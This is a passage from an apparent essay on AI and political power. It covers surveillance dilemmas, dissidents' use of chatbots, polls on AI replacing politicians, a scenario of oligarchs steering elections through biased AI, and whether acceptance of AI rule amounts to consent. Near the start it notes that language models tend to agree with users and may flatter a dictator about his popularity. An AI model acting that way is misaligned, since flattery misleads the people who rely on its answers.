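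A ruler who receives good information may still ignore it. By September 1989 the Stasi was reporting that even loyal Party members had lost confidence in the leadership. Honecker said after his fall that he had never paid much attention to such reports, since he could have got the same information from the Western media. AI might make this worse, because language models tend to agree with their users. A dictator who asks one how popular he is may get a flattering answer.

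The dilemma would change if AI systems gathered the information and acted on it without any person directing them. Citizens would still disguise their behaviour and the systems would still learn from the misleading data, but no ruler's survival would depend on noticing the resulting mistakes.

### Whether AI helps the opposition

Dissidents can also use AI to translate foreign reports, check official statistics, or write a leaflet in a minority language. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

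A chatbot might also inform people who have little interest in foreign news, like the students in Beijing whom Chen and Yang studied, who had free access to it but seldom looked at it. Someone who asks why her father's pension is late could learn about a censored scandal without visiting a news site. But she would need a model whose answers included this information. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, and a Chinese company that runs a chatbot may have to give the police a record of her questions. She could avoid leaving that record by running a downloaded model on her own computer, but Liu and colleagues found that even some downloadable models were more likely to refuse requests about China.

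There is little direct evidence so far that AI has helped people organise against an autocrat. The closest good evidence concerns social media. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, and the protests against electoral fraud in December 2011. To separate VK's effect from that of local politics, they used the fact that it had spread faster in cities that happened to be home to more of its founder's fellow students. They found that 10 per cent more VK users in a city led to 19 per cent more protesters. VK also increased support for the government, so it seems to have increased protest by helping existing opponents coordinate. Businessmen close to the Kremlin later took control of the company, and police have since used posts on VK to prosecute the people who wrote them.

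AI may be less useful for coordinating protests than VK was. Someone who would march only in a large crowd needs to know that others will come. In 2011 a Muscovite could see that thousands of people, including some of her friends, had signed up for a demonstration. AI can now produce thousands of convincing fake supporters at almost no cost, and the police can use it to pose as organisers and see who replies. People who realise this will pay less attention to messages from strangers and more to friends they have met and crowds they can see. A crowd in a city square is still very hard to fake, but the police can easily film the faces in it.

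## Whether people would accept rule by AI systems

Rulers who use AI to watch or persuade people expect some resistance, but people might also accept AI in government willingly, either because they think it would make better decisions than politicians or because it would save them trouble. No country has yet handed its government to AI systems, so the evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions, a few experiments, and disputes over software that governments already use.

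### Helping politicians or replacing them

Support for AI in politics depends on how much power the AI would have. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, analysed online polls of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan from November 2024. Respondents rated two uses of AI in politics from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan, while "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the second use the lowest score.

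*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023) reports a survey of 1,115 Germans, conducted before ChatGPT came out, about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to standing for election. Respondents were reluctant. Only routine paperwork had an average rating above the middle of the scale, and about one person in ten gave at least a middling score to the uses that would replace politicians. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, describes an earlier German experiment in which people regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported officials.

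In a 2021 survey, IE University in Spain asked people about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. Support ranged from 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain, which seemed to show much more enthusiasm for replacing parliamentarians with AI. König points out that the wording gave people who simply wanted fewer politicians a reason to say yes.

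König also asked people what they wanted from democracy. Those who valued competing opinions and the chance to contest decisions were less willing to let AI replace politicians, as were people with a populist view, who wanted politicians to carry out the single true will of the people. Support was higher among people who thought a government should give the majority whatever it currently wants, and among those who preferred to leave politics to professionals and not be bothered with it. Surprisingly, people who wanted experts to govern were no more favourable to AI than others, perhaps because they had human experts in mind. All of König's measures together explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in support for replacing politicians, so people's ideas of democracy only weakly predict their support.

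### The poll of young American voters

Rasmussen Reports, an American polling company, and the Heartland Institute polled 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025. They found that 41 per cent would support giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy and 49 per cent would oppose it, with a margin of error of 3 points (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 2025).

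The full wording, in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), led people towards agreement. The pollsters first told people that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of government officials and politicians, then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support taking power away from "most human lawmakers". The two similar questions that followed also began with a problem. In one, the pollsters mentioned dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court before asking whether AI should determine people's rights, and 36 per cent said yes. In the other, they mentioned the war in Ukraine before asking about giving AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, and 35 per cent agreed.

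Heartland is a free-market campaigning organisation, and the poll's toplines list StoppingSocialism.com as its partner. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Donald Kendal, who directs Heartland's Socialism Research Center, as saying that young voters believe the current system is failing them. Kendal told Rasmussen that the results showed an emerging "AI strong man mentality" among people disillusioned with institutions. Heartland warns against big government, so it had an interest in an alarming result, though that does not make the answers false.

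Kendal's explanation is doubtful. König found very little sign that discontent with politics makes people favour AI, and Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were more willing to let AI assist politicians. The Heartland Institute (2025) reports that 55 per cent of self-described conservative young voters backed AI policymaking, a higher share than in the whole sample. People on the right were also more favourable in Britain. The 41 per cent probably includes some people who want AI to govern and others who were complaining about Congress, but the poll can't separate them.

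### Whether people get used to AI decisions

People might become more willing to accept AI in government once they have taken orders from it elsewhere. The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this in an experiment on more than 1,500 American workers, which King's College London summarises in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). In February 2023 the researchers hired people online for a short comment-sorting task. Half learned that an algorithm had assigned their task, and the rest learned that a named member of staff had. Some heard that they had earned the better-paid task, and others that they weren't suited to it.

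Working for an algorithm made people less satisfied and less diligent. One rejected worker complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". But when a seemingly different employer surveyed the workers several days later, their views on using AI in policing, welfare and other public policy had not changed, whether the algorithm had favoured them or not.

The comments participants read had more effect. Some participants sorted experts' predictions about AI, which were either mostly hopeful or mostly worried, while others sorted comments about fashion. Those who read the hopeful predictions were later 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read the worried ones were 8 points less likely. Even people who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading about the benefits. Opinions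 on parole and other punishments of individuals hardly changed.

An eight-minute task can't show what ten years under an AI manager would do to someone's politics. Only 15 per cent of the workers had heard much about ChatGPT when they took part, so they may have had weaker opinions than people do now. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that contact with AI automatically makes people accept it in government. It also suggests that a government or company could raise support with good publicity, at least for uses that don't involve punishing anyone.

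Acceptance of AI rule might also grow if people come to think less of human officials. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people prompted to think about decisions by AI then judged human decision-makers more harshly. Few Americans seem ready to give up human managers, though. In a Quinnipiac University poll described in TechRadar's *More and more workers say they'd be happy with an AI boss*, 15 per cent would accept an AI boss, and about four in five preferred a person.

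### Resistance to AI, and what people do about it

Much of the American public wants AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults a few weeks earlier, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent to continue it (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 64 per cent answered "not much" or "not at all".

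Concern extends beyond America. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries where Swedish political scientists ran a survey experiment in December 2025: Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. The Chinese government already regulates AI, so supporting regulation is also the safe answer for Chinese respondents.

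These attitudes are a poor guide to what people will do. In another poll, in February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in AI, yet 63 per cent had used it. These findings are compatible, since someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe without wanting it to set her taxes. But people also put up with technologies they think are harmful. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* notes that only 27 per cent of Americans believed in 2020 that genetically modified food was safe. Most maize and soya grown in America is genetically modified, so many of the doubters must eat it regularly.

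Support for AI in government may be equally untested. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60 per cent of people would approve of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also describes a candidate in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, who ran as an "AI mayor". His support fell from one election to the next, and he received only 516 votes in 2022. Very few voters took the chance to put AI in government, though they may have been rejecting an obscure candidate more than the idea.

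People have acted when software visibly harmed them. In August 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams had been cancelled, and many received lower grades than expected. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and the government abandoned the results within days. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of child-benefit fraud, partly because of a biased algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first in the general election two months later, and he stayed in office.

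A general worry about AI gives people less to act on. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either main party is better at handling AI, so even a voter who cares about it may not know whom to vote for. Data centres, by contrast, have become an issue in some important races before the November elections, perhaps because residents can object to a particular building. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects driverless trucks to take his job, told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people in May, found that 78 per cent felt they had little or no say in how AI is developed and regulated. If AI came to govern them, many of these people might acquiesce out of resignation while still telling pollsters that they objected.

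### Prosperous voters who no longer decide anything

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a more comfortable form of acquiescence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but nobody has a job and everyone lives on payments from the state. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates using biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so only candidates who suit the companies get through. The candidates compete over who will pay people most. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people read and believe. Voters are "happy to go along with this" because they are getting richer.

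These voters approve of the results and do not care how they came about. Fear plays almost no part in their approval. They resemble the people in König's survey who wanted satisfactory results from politics without having to take part, and who were more open than others to AI making decisions in place of politicians. Their approval also depends on ignorance, because some of them would presumably object if they knew who was deciding whether to go to war.

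Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that hardly anyone wants this outcome, since voters distrust AI companies, groups that fought for the vote would not give it up, and most of today's rich and powerful people would lose influence too. Hadshar replied that nobody would have to take away the vote. She said change might come too fast for people to understand, and voters might be busy with other issues, such as larger payments or rights for the AI systems they were dating. She also accepted that manual workers might become more valuable for a time, while AI replaced office work, and could use that leverage to strengthen democratic institutions.

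Norway is a partial counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Hadshar answers that oil provides roughly 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state as its own property. AI might eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether Norway's democracy survived because it was already strong or because the country never depended so heavily on oil.

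The least convincing step in her story is the choice of candidates. American parties choose most of their candidates in primaries, where millions of people vote, so the companies would also have to mislead those voters or keep rival candidates from being heard. Money and biased AI advisers could help with both, but a competing company or a disappointed billionaire would have a strong reason to expose what the companies were doing.

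The arrangement could also be fragile in a recession. When a Chinese factory closes, only its workers suffer. If everyone lived on the same payment, a cut would reach every household on the same day, and each person would know that her neighbours had lost money too. That would make protest much easier to coordinate, although people without jobs could no longer strike.

### How AI rule would differ from a dictatorship

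In an AI-dominated institution, AI systems do most of the work and make or prepare most decisions. A few people may control those systems, as Hadshar's oligarchs do, or nobody may effectively direct them. Such an institution would differ from an ordinary dictatorship in several ways that affect whether people put up with it.

With no visible ruler, people would find it harder to know whom to blame. A family that loses its housing benefit through the combined effect of four AI systems has no obvious person to accuse. Even a politician in charge can blame the software. After the 2020 exam results, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But nobody feels loyal to a benefits system, and Pickering and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake. A single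 bad system is therefore easy to drop. Overall, the lack of a visible ruler would probably still strengthen acquiescence, because a protest movement needs someone who can meet its demands.

AI systems do not die, so rule by them would avoid the period after a leader's death when the successor is not yet secure. This would add a limited amount of stability, because most autocracies already survive a leader's natural death. But a succession also gives people a time when they all expect that something might change. Replacing an AI model probably wouldn't create that expectation, because companies already replace their models every few months and few citizens would notice a change in the model that drafts their laws. Without a ruler's death to wait for, people may acquiesce, or they may decide to act sooner. If the systems serve a few people, succession would still matter, because those people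 will age and quarrel over who inherits control.

AI could also gain authority through convenience. People usually notice when a dictator takes power, but when a tax office gradually hands its work to AI, no single step seems worth a protest. König warns that citizens who accept unaccountable AI for its convenience and efficiency could drift into a kind of paternalism, and Hadshar expects people to need AI to keep up with the volume of information. Relying on AI in this way would strengthen acquiescence in ordinary times. In a crisis, people who had accepted the system because it was useful would have little reason to defend it against someone who offered to run it better. They might still not want to abolish it, because if the payments stopped, most people would want the system repaired quickly.

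Finally, people might have no way to opt out. Subjects of a dictatorship can sometimes emigrate, and the thousands of East Germans who left through Hungary in 1989 encouraged others to march at home. If every country relied on similar AI, emigrating would change little and nobody could point to a better-run country nearby, which would encourage resignation. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an easy exit can weaken protest by drawing away the people who care most. If those people had to stay, some would organise. The lack of an exit would probably keep most people quiet but increase resistance from a determined minority.

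### Whether acceptance would amount to consent

To consent to rule by AI, people would need to know who or what makes the decisions, have a real alternative, and be able to withdraw their agreement.

The voters in Hadshar's scenario meet none of the conditions for consent. They know the size of their payments but not who decides foreign policy. Every candidate they can vote for is acceptable to the same companies. They can replace the president without changing who holds power, and they have no jobs, so they can't strike. They may be sincerely pleased with their lives, but they don't know that the oligarchs rule them, so they haven't agreed to it.

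If no person directs the AI systems, people might lack information even though nobody is hiding it, because officials could not explain how the systems reach their decisions. A real alternative might exist, such as a slower and poorer government run by people. The ability to withdraw consent would depend on whether anyone still knew how to do the work. Suppose a city dismisses 200 benefits officers and replaces them with AI, and ten years later its council votes to bring back human decisions. The council has the legal power to do so, but it would have to recruit and train 200 people while claimants waited for their money, so it might well reverse its vote.

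Existing democracies would also fail a strict version of this test, since most citizens never agreed to be governed by them. But voters in a working democracy can learn a good deal about who makes decisions, choose between real rivals, and remove a government they dislike. The way governments are introducing AI compares badly with that. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers in the United States, Colombia and Australia were not really listening when they consulted their citizens about AI. Officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders, many of whom have a stake in how AI is regulated.

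The 41 per cent in the Rasmussen poll have not consented either, because they gave an opinion about a hypothetical system without knowing who would build it or how anyone could turn it off.

A city could come much closer to real consent. It might try AI in its benefits office for two years, publish the results, and hold a vote on whether to continue. It would repeat the vote every four years and keep enough trained staff to take the work back. Residents who voted yes could fairly be said to have agreed. Those who voted no would not have agreed, but they might accept the result as fair, which political scientists call losers' consent.

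AI may be able to make people more willing to accept decisions they disagree with. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people saw a decision go against their stated preference. Some of them explored a display of other people's experiences with the issue, collected by an AI interviewer, and this made them more likely to see the decision as legitimate. Such a display could help people understand why their neighbours voted differently. But a government could also use it to get people to accept decisions they never had any power to change, and their belief that those decisions were legitimate would then not be evidence of consent.

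Locke argued that a father's promise can't bind his son. By the same reasoning, even a well-informed vote for rule by AI would not bind the voters' children, who would have to decide for themselves. They might never have dealt with a human official, and would then know less about the alternative than their parents did. Their agreement would be better informed if they could see how cities or countries still run by people were doing.
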